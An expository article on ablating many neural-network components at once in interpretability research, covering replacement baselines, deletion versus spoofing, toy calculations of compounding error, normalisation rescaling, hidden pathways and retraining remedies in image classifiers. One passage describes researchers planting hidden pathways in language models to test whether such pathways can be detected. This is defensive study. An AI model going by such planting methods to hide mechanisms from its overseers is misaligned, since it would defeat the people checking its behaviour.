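# Ablating many network components at once: how off-distribution effects build up and how to correct for them

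## What ablation replaces and what it is meant to measure

Ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the output of one part with another value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the result with an ordinary run. If the result hardly changes, the part probably mattered little for that input, but if the network fails, the part probably did something the task requires. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms networks learn in training.

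If a network fails after a part is overwritten, that doesn't necessarily mean the part was important. Training prepares a network for the internal states that ordinary inputs produce, and an overwritten value can put it into a state unlike any of those, which researchers call off-distribution. The network may then fail because it lacks information it needed or because the inserted value disrupts later computation, and the drop in performance alone doesn't show which. Overwriting one part may disturb the network only slightly, but many experiments overwrite hundreds or thousands of parts in the same run, which is called joint ablation, and the disturbances can build up. They usually make the overwritten parts look more important than they are. Sometimes the inserted values improve performance instead, which makes an incomplete explanation of the network look complete.

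### Components and the running sum

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which represents the token itself, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

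Two kinds of unit do the writing. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers, which consist of many simple units called neurons, work on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer *i* as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where r is the residual stream, a the combined output of that layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits into probabilities. A component, in what follows, is any part of the network whose output a researcher can replace on its own: a neuron, a head, a whole MLP layer, or a connection between two of these.

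Because the stream is a sum, replacing a head's output only requires subtracting one vector and adding another. Elhage and colleagues point out that information written to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. A value inserted at layer 2 can therefore still be present at layer 30, after every layer in between has had access to it.

Before a component reads the stream, a normalisation layer rescales the sum to a standard size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each entry x by √(ε + mean of x²), where the mean runs over all entries of the vector and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor therefore depends on everything in the stream. If an ablation halves the length of the vector, the contributions it left untouched reach the next component at twice their usual strength.

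Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That simplification is reasonable for small interventions, but joint ablation can change the scaling a great deal. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) count the nonlinearity and the coupling between components that normalisation adds among the obstacles to interpretability. They removed the normalisation layers from every GPT-2 model with little harm to performance (cross-entropy loss rose by 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL), but ordinary transformers still have them.

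### Circuits, and why testing one disables nearly everything else

A circuit is a set of components that, according to some hypothesis, performs a particular task. All the other components form its complement. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define what a circuit computes by means of ablation: the circuit's output on an input is whatever the full model outputs when every component outside the circuit has a replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, put this as

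F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every a outside C,

where M is the model, C the circuit, a an internal output and ã its replacement. "Do" is the notation of causal inference for setting a value by force.

Faithfulness is the degree to which F behaves like M. There are many ways to score it. Arora and colleagues take some measure m of performance, for instance the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and compute

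(m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated)),

averaging the top and the bottom over a dataset. A score of 1 means that the circuit recovers all of the model's performance on this measure, and 0 that it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

Because of how a circuit is defined, testing one requires joint ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes exploratory work, in which researchers typically replace components one at a time to see which ones matter, from confirmatory work, in which they replace many at once. The hypothesis that certain components suffice for a task implies that the task does not need any of the others, and the direct way to check this is to disable all the others together.

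Circuits are small, so ablating everything outside one means ablating nearly the whole network. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts a name in a certain kind of sentence with a circuit covering 1.1% of the pairs of attention head and token position, so their test ablates the other 98.9%. Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons, while replacing the values of the other neurons, of which there are more than 450,000. The five models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, or between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A circuit with a tenth of the heads and MLP layers would leave about 210 to 1,070 of them to ablate.

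The number of replacements also depends on whether the researcher ablates nodes or edges. Node ablation replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, while edge ablation replaces it for only one of them. Edge ablation is possible because each component's input is a sum, and a researcher can change one term of that sum for one component alone. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 156 heads and MLP layers. The edge count is higher partly because each head reads the residual stream in three separate places. With a circuit of 1,000 edges, the researcher has to ablate the other 31,491.

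Edge ablation tests hypotheses about connections more exactly than node ablation does, and the choice between them can change the result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from five small language models. Apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all outgoing edges of the circuit's nodes than when they kept only the edges that the search had selected. However, edge ablation can make two components in the same layer read different versions of the same residual stream, which never happens in an ordinary run.

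Li and Janson measure the damage with the ablation loss gap, Δ, which is the loss that an ablation adds, averaged over inputs from the task. The loss is computed against the full model's own predictions instead of the correct answers. For language models the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the ablated model gives the same probabilities as the full one and grows quickly when the ablated model gives low probability to an output that the full model rates as likely. One reason to use the full model's predictions is that a model may be less accurate on one task in exchange for being more accurate on others. If the target were the correct answers, a subset of its components could then score better than the full model on that task while leaving out part of what the model does. No subset can score better than the full model when the target is the full model's own predictions.

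### What goes in place of the output

None of this specifies which value to insert. Let A(x) be a component's normal output on input x, and let a be the baseline, the value that replaces A(x).

Zero ablation sets a = 0, which removes everything the component contributes, including whatever is the same on every input. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average output as a built-in offset. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments.

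Mean ablation sets a = E[A(X′)], the component's average output over inputs X′ from a reference dataset. Resample ablation sets a = A(X′), the component's output on a single donor input X′ drawn at random from that dataset. Both remove what distinguishes x from the other inputs but keep what is constant across the dataset, which zero ablation destroys. For example, suppose every sentence in the dataset has the form "The [landmark] is in". Mean-ablating a component erases any information it carried about which landmark the sentence names, but preserves any signal that a place name comes next.

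Miller and colleagues give a case in which this difference changes the circuit. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program rather than learned in training. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries information that the program uses only to tell positions apart, and positions are the same for every input. Under resample ablation the edge is dispensable, because the donor input supplies identical positional information. Under zero ablation the edge is necessary. Neither result is wrong, because the researcher's choice of baseline determines, often without the researcher noticing, whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

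Mean ablation can insert a vector that the component never produces on any single input, just as the average of points spread around a circle lies inside the circle, where there are no points. Resample ablation always inserts an output that the component really produces, but this output carries details of the donor that are unrelated to x.

Counterfactual ablation uses a deliberately chosen donor, setting a = A(π(x)), where π turns each prompt x into a matched one that differs only in the detail under study. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacement outputs from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the type of statement, while those from "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language but keep the landmark. The method removes only the information that differs between the two prompts, so it is precise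 and tends to keep internal states closer to normal. But someone has to devise the matched prompts, which Li and Janson note may be impossible for some tasks. They also class the method as partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on x and may carry useful information about it. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total because the inserted value is independent of x.

Gaussian noise ablation adds noise to a component's original output, giving a = A(x) + Z, where Z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The larger the noise, the less information survives. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which proposes a way to test interpretability hypotheses, criticises this method because the noise takes the model off-distribution and may have no effect where the original output is much larger than the noise.

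The best-known version adds noise to the embeddings of a few key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of embeddings in general, and this affects every later component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the key tokens for similar ones, using factual prompts given to GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the prompt, restored the normal outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how far this recovered the right answer. The peak effect was two to five times larger with noise than with swapped tokens, so whether the same layers looked important for factual recall could depend on the type of corruption. They suspect that noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms, though they call their evidence tentative.

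*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) discards A(x) and draws each coordinate of the replacement from a normal distribution with that coordinate's usual mean and spread. This removes all information about x and preserves the typical size of the output, but not how its coordinates normally vary together.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways any such replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later computation needed. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. The replacement can lead the model to process x as if it were a different input, or it can conflict with what the untouched components carry and produce later states that did not occur in training.

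The prompt "The Colosseum is in" can show both. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single component carries the identity of the landmark. If a researcher deletes this information by overwriting the component's output with a value that points to no particular landmark, the model still predicts a place name but spreads its probability over many cities. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output from "The Louvre is in", the model confidently predicts "Paris". Both interventions remove the information about the Colosseum, but the second also gives the model false information. Now suppose that two components carry the landmark and only one of them gets the Louvre value. The residual stream then contains traces of both buildings, although the sentence names only one, and the model's response is hard to predict.

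The two kinds of damage can differ greatly in size. Li and Janson imagine a model with two possible inputs and two labels that always puts all its probability on the right label. If the deciding information is deleted, the model should split its prediction evenly, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the other input's information is inserted instead, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. In a less extreme case, where the full model puts 99% on Rome and 1% on Paris, an even split gives a loss of about 0.64 and a reversed prediction gives about 4.5, roughly seven times as much, although the model has lost the same fact in both.

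Spoofing differs slightly from going off-distribution. Li and Janson observe that, strictly speaking, almost any intervention on an internal component is off-distribution, because the components' values are so closely related that one can nearly compute a neuron's value from its neighbours in the same layer. Changing one value alone yields a combination that no input produces. This is often harmless, since later components respond to the new value as they would have to the old one. Conversely, replacing every relevant output with its value from the Louvre prompt can produce a natural internal state and still lead to "Paris".

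The ablation loss gap combines the effects of deletion and spoofing. For a single component, it may be possible to keep spoofing small by choosing the baseline well. Li and Janson's optimal ablation does this by searching for the constant that raises the loss least. A circuit test uses the same measure but replaces many components at once. Each replacement shifts the residual stream and changes the scale at which later components read everything else in it, and those components then respond to the combined result. If the model fails after a thousand components have been replaced, the loss gap doesn't show how much of the failure is due to lost information.

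## How replacement errors add up: worked toy networks

The build-up is easiest to see in a toy network simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a hundred components each write one number to the same direction of the residual stream, and a later component reads only the total. Over ordinary inputs, the numbers vary independently, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The means add up to 50. Because the numbers are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) also add, so the total has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

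### Systematic and random errors

Zero-ablating one component lowers the total by 0.5 on average, or 0.05 standard deviations, which is far too little to stand out from ordinary variation. Zero-ablating 80 components lowers it by 40 on average, or 4 standard deviations. If the totals follow a normal distribution, ordinary inputs produce a total that low about once in 30,000 cases.

In general, zeroing k of n components that have mean μ and standard deviation σ shifts the total by

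kμ / (σ√n)

standard deviations. For a fixed share of the components, this grows with the square root of n. Zeroing 80% of 10,000 such components would shift the total by 40 standard deviations instead of 4.

Mean ablation avoids the shift. When 80 of the 100 components are fixed at their mean output of 0.5, the total still averages 50, but its standard deviation falls from 10 to √20, or about 4.5, because only the other 20 components vary. Resample ablation preserves both the average and the standard deviation, so the new total looks typical when viewed alone. But its correlation with the original total is only 0.2, because 80 of the 100 outputs now come from other inputs.

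The average squared difference between the new total and the original is

- zero ablation: k²μ² + kσ²
- mean ablation: kσ²
- resample ablation: 2kσ²

The k² term arises because zeroing each component pushes the total in the same direction on average. Random errors partly cancel, so their squared sum grows only in proportion to k. Resampling has twice the error of mean ablation because it removes one random deviation and inserts another.

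For a single component, the error is 1.25 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resampling, so zero ablation does less damage than resampling. With four components, zero ablation and resampling produce equal errors. With 80, the errors are 1,680 for zero ablation, 80 for mean ablation and 160 for resampling. A baseline that works well when ablating one component can therefore be by far the worst when ablating many at once.

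This also affects the additivity ratio, which is the effect of ablating a set of components together divided by the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. If damage is proportional to squared error, the ratio is 1 for mean and resample ablation. For zero ablation it is 1,680 / (80 × 1.25), or 16.8. The 80 components in this network are independent and the ratio comes entirely from the baseline, but a researcher who found such a ratio might conclude that the components back each other up.

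### What normalisation does to the remaining components

Now suppose that every entry of the residual stream is a total of this kind and that the stream passes through RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the typical size of an entry. That size is normally √(50² + 10²), or about 51. Zeroing 80 of the hundred components behind each entry reduces it to √(10² + 20), or about 11, so each remaining component reaches the next layer at 4.7 times its usual strength. The normalised totals are nearly back to their usual size, but they now come from 20 components instead of a hundred.

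LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average entry and then divides by the standard deviation of the entries. The subtraction removes the constant part, so zero and mean ablation have the same effect. In both cases the divisor falls from 10 to 4.5, and the remaining components arrive at 2.2 times their usual strength.

| Baseline for 80 of 100 components | Average total | Standard deviation | Typical error | Strength of the rest after RMSNorm | Strength of the rest after LayerNorm |
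|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 50 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 10 | 4.5 | 41 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 50 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| Resample | 50 | 10 | 12.6 | 1 | 1 |

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same magnification in real models, even with one head ablated. They were studying self-repair, in which a model loses less from an ablation than the ablated head had been contributing. For a head in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can compensate, they derive

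Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Here S and S′ are the normalisation divisors before and after the ablation, "logit" is the original score of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to that score. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's contribution falls by 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss and the logit falls by only 0.21.

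Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for one head of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Their explanation is that a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector, and an unrelated replacement does not restore the length. Even resampling therefore shrinks the divisor in practice, although it does not in the network of independent components. They roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged across many layers.

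The effect also distorts measurements made after a joint ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes three heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, then looks for backups that take over by ranking the other heads by how much more damage ablating each one now does. Removing only these three heads caused enough rescaling to make unrelated heads look more important. When the ablated model was rerun with the divisors from the normal run, the known backups kept about 80% of their increase, while the average increase of the other heads fell below zero. The ranking also separated the backups from the other heads better, with a score of 0.983 instead of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

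### Correlated components and shared donors

Real components do not vary independently. In a toy example, the outputs of two components each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.9. When one output is large and positive, the other is usually large and negative, so they nearly cancel. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45.

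Resampling the two components from separate donor inputs removes their correlation and raises the variance of the sum to 2. The standard deviation is then 1.41, about 3.2 times the normal value, even though each component's output is one it really produces. If components are positively correlated, separate donors reduce the spread of the sum instead. The sum of 80 components with pairwise correlations of 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 27, which falls to 9 when every component has its own donor.

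Taking both outputs from a shared donor preserves the relation between them, so the standard deviation of their sum stays at 0.45. But the inconsistency is now between the pair and the untouched components. Suppose an untouched third component has the same standard deviation as the pair's sum and a correlation of −0.9 with it. The total of all three normally has a standard deviation of 0.2. With a shared donor for the pair, it rises to 0.63, again 3.2 times the normal value, because the third component's output offsets the pair's sum on the original input, not the donor's sum.

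Cancellation can also make a joint ablation less damaging than a single one. Mean-ablating one member of the original pair leaves the other uncancelled and gives an average squared error of 1. Mean-ablating both gives an error of only 0.2, so the additivity ratio is 0.2/2 = 0.1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a similar effect in GPT-2 small's name-prediction task. They replaced head outputs with those from a matched prompt that has no repeated name. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the right name's advantage over the wrong one by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the advantage by 1.44 logits. Once the circuit is ablated, their outputs raise the wrong name relative to the right one, and ablating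 them too raises the right name's advantage by 1.08 logits.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of a joint replacement equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Ten components have 1,013 such subsets, and 80 have more than 10²⁴, so testing each subset separately is out of the question. The terms are not necessarily large. For one component and everything that bypasses it, the interaction is at most

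(distance the component's output moves) × (distance the rest moves) × (maximum curvature of later computation).

If later computation is linear, the curvature is zero and single effects add up. If it is curved, the interaction can grow with both distances, which is a reason to choose donors close to the original input. The researchers checked this by ranking heads by the damage from corrupting each one in a normal run, then by the benefit from restoring it in a corrupted run. Without interactions, the two rankings would be identical. Their correlation was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where the two prompts differ by one word, but as low as 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differ more.

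Single replacements cannot always reveal these interactions, however precisely a researcher measures their effects. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers a component A whose output a feeds a later component B with output b. Suppose B normally computes b = ma + c. Replacing A moves the pair (a, b) along this line, because B recomputes its output. Replacing B changes b while a stays at its normal value a₀, so the pair moves along the line a = a₀. The product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is zero on both lines. Adding a nonzero multiple of this product to an explanation of the model therefore changes its predictions for joint replacements but not for single ones.

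Such invisible terms account for 30% of the dimensions of all cubic functions that might describe the model with two components and 71.4% with five. The same formula gives about 97% for twenty. These figures hold only for straight-line connections. The simplest invisible term has degree five through a normalisation layer, and there is none through a softmax, the function that attention uses to distribute its weights.

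Kadu and colleagues also examined 185 runs with pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Replacing one output at a time always revealed at least some of the predicted interaction, but in 171 of the runs the interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both outputs were replaced together. The interaction can still be small. When they directly tested one connection in the name-prediction circuit, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

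### Natural parts in unnatural combinations

An internal state can be unnatural even if each of its coordinates has an ordinary value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this first for a disc in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A researcher who combines the first coordinate of one natural state, (u₁, u₂), with the second coordinate of another, (v₁, v₂), gets (u₁, v₂), which lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². For example, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc, but combining them gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, or about 41% more than the radius.

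Their general theorem identifies the regions that no such swap can leave. Such a region must contain every combination of permitted values, because any combination can be built by starting from a natural state with the chosen value for the first coordinate and swapping in the other values one by one from natural states that have them. Among convex regions, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Coordinate swaps are therefore guaranteed to be safe only when the coordinates place no constraints on each other. Li and Janson's observation that a neuron's neighbours nearly determine its value suggests that real networks are far from meeting this condition.

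Grant and colleagues use two donors, but their example extends to more. In a d-dimensional ball of radius r centered at the origin, suppose there are d donors, and donor i has the value r in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. Taking coordinate i from donor i, for every i, produces (r, r, …, r), which is r√d from the origin. No combination can be further out, because no coordinate of a natural state exceeds r in absolute value. With 100 donors, the distance can reach ten times the radius.

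This worst case requires every donor to be extreme in the coordinate that the researcher takes from it, which is rare for random donors. If two points are drawn uniformly from a disc, taking one coordinate from each gives a point outside the disc only about 9.5% of the time (exactly 1/2 − 4/π²). If donors lie at random on a sphere of radius r in d dimensions, each squared coordinate averages r²/d, so combining d coordinates from d donors gives a squared length that averages r². In high dimensions, the length also stays close to r, typically differing by only about 7% for d = 100.

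A state can have a normal length and still be unnatural. For example, if two coordinates are equal in every natural state, taking the first from (1, 1) and the second from (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which has the same length as both but unequal coordinates.

Mean ablation can break the same rule. If both coordinates average 0, replacing only the first one with its mean turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The mean can also be a value the component never outputs, such as the centre of a circle when the outputs are spread evenly around it. With a hundred independent components of this kind, each with its own pair of coordinates and a circle of radius r centred on zero, the full state has length 10r. Mean-ablating 80 of them reduces this to about 4.5r, and a normalisation layer would then magnify the other 20 by a factor of 2.2, as before.

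### A unit that fires only after an intervention

An unnatural state is a problem if later components respond to it in a way they never respond to natural ones. Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, where this happens. It has three hidden units with a ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative number:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
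- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns a state to class A if the sum of the three outputs is positive. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class-B state to try to turn it into class A.

| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
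| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch flips the decision in both cases. In case 2 the flip comes through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of the natural class-A states. In case 1 it comes only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call a unit, direction or subcircuit like this a hidden pathway. Someone who looked only at the output would take both flips as evidence of how the network normally recognises class A, which would be wrong in case 1.

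The patch changes three inputs at once. In case 1, changing only one or two of them leaves all the hidden units inactive, while changing all three activates unit 3. A researcher who tested the changes individually or in pairs would miss this pathway.

Grant and colleagues also move the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural class-A states. Unit 3 stops firing and the flip disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the flip. The result is less conclusive than that, because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average class-A state, where no unit fires at all. In case 2, the same correction leads to the same point and also removes the flip, even though case 2 never used unit 3. So the network does not assign the average class-A state to class A, and replacing a state with an average can switch off normal pathways as well as activate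 hidden ones.

A hidden pathway can also be active without any visible effect. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value can push the decision towards a third class, C. After the case 1 patch, the network predicts C once the context value exceeds 0.75, while on natural inputs no value below 1 makes it predict C. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would not reveal this change. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change.

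### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call any departure from the natural states "divergence" and distinguish harmless from pernicious cases. Divergence is harmless to many claims if it does not affect later computation. In the four-input network, adding any multiple of (2, 0, 5, −3) to a state, however large, leaves all three hidden units unchanged. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant change that undermines the researcher's claim. Whether it is pernicious depends on the claim. The case 1 patch is good evidence that adding the vector makes the network output class A, but poor evidence that the network normally reaches class A this way.

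Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in real language models for three kinds of intervention. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tested mean-difference patches and reconstructions of the model's states by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few features. In another model of about the same size, they tested distributed alignment search, which learns directions that carry a chosen variable and then swaps in their values from another input. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud of states into another. For all three methods, the intervened states were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. This establishes that divergence is common, but not that it is pernicious, and none of the three experiments ablated many components together.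 They also propose a training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, that keeps intervened states closer to natural ones.

An intervened state's distance from natural states is a poor guide to harm. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen then tested whether the distance from the intervened state to its nearest natural neighbour could identify which successful interventions had produced the intended answer through a planted pathway. This scored between 0.20 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about gendered pronouns it scored below chance for every model, so successes through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than successes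 through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism often takes a larger one.

A check on later computation worked better. It forced every later neuron back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. The disc example shows why, since the point (r, r) is outside the disc even though each of its coordinates is within the natural range. Neurons replaced with their outputs from separate donors always pass such a check themselves, however unnatural their combination.

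Liu and Chen then applied the range check to the unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a search barred from using the directions that carry the normal signal, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on such neurons. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring about out-of-range neurons, but those interventions changed the state at one place, and a circuit test changes it at hundreds or thousands. The low rate also does not rule out dependence on combinations of in-range neurons, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that kind.

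## Deleting units and pixels from image classifiers, and retraining to compensate

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years before circuit tests became common in language models. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks are small by current standards and later work has mostly left the model unchanged and looked for better replacement values. But the earlier researchers tried the most direct remedy, training networks on the unfamiliar states that deletion produces.

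### Ablating units one after another

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual units than networks that learn general patterns. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer residual network for photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces as it slides over the image.

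They trained copies of each network after shuffling some share of the labels, since a network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. Then they set units to zero one after another and plotted accuracy against the number ablated, repeating this for ten random orders. In the digit network they ablated units in every layer, and in the other two they ablated feature maps in the last three layers. Every curve starts near 100%, because they measured accuracy on the training data, and ends at chance.

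The curves fell sooner for networks trained on shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

So the curves are useful for comparing networks, but they don't show how many units a network needs. Memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to every unit, which suggests that their steeper decline comes partly from a general fragility to disturbance.

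Morcos and colleagues also compared mean and zero ablation on CIFAR-10. Mean ablation did more damage, so they used zero throughout. In the toy network, by contrast, zeroing 80 components was by far the worst choice. They don't explain their result, but there are two plausible reasons. Their units use the ReLU function, so they often output zero, while a unit that is inactive on most images and strongly active on a few rarely outputs its mean. Also, later units in a real network have both positive and negative weights, so many of the shifts that zeroing causes can cancel, unlike those in the toy network.

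*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports the opposite result for a model called DINOv3. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some, including DINOv3, also have register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and give the model somewhere to keep global information. The experiment replaced all four registers after every layer. Zeroing them cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, but accuracy was 62.1% with their mean values and 62.0% with registers from other images. For the token that summarises the image, however, mean ablation left accuracy at 0.1%, the same as zeroing. Which baseline does less damage therefore depends on the values a component normally produces and on how much they vary between images.

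The build-up from joint ablation can be large in image classifiers too. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the image patches in sequence. Mean-ablating a single block lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Ablating all blocks of one type together lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from ablating them one at a time.

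To test whether the size of the disturbance explained this, Kousar and Zia shuffled the channels of the change that each ablation makes. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed. For single blocks, it did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablation. For groups of blocks, the real ablations compounded far more than the shuffled ones, and Kousar and Zia conclude that the blocks compensate for each other in ways that depend on their content. That is probably right, but the control only rules out size as the explanation. A real ablation changes the state along directions that later layers use, while a shuffled one may mostly change directions they ignore, so the extra compounding could come from both spoofing and lost information.

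### Removing pixels and training again

Removing pixels from a classifier's input raises the same difficulty. Many interpretability methods score each pixel by its importance to the classifier's decision, and a common way to test them is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and see how quickly accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that classifiers never see images altered this way in training, so the drop in accuracy may have little to do with the information removed.

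Their alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces a fraction of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each condition. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, when they chose the pixels at random.

| Pixels replaced | ImageNet | Food-101 (dishes) | Birdsnap (bird species) |
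|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| 10% | 72.65 | 80.66 | 60.11 |
| 30% | 71.02 | 78.30 | 55.65 |
| 50% | 69.13 | 75.80 | 51.10 |
| 70% | 67.06 | 72.98 | 46.45 |
| 90% | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |

Without retraining, replacing 90% of the pixels reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.5%, so retraining recovers about 63 of the 76 points lost. These results don't justify attributing exactly those 63 points to unfamiliar images and the other 13 to missing information, because the new network's accuracy measures how well a network can learn to use the remaining pixels, and the original network may have relied on different ones.

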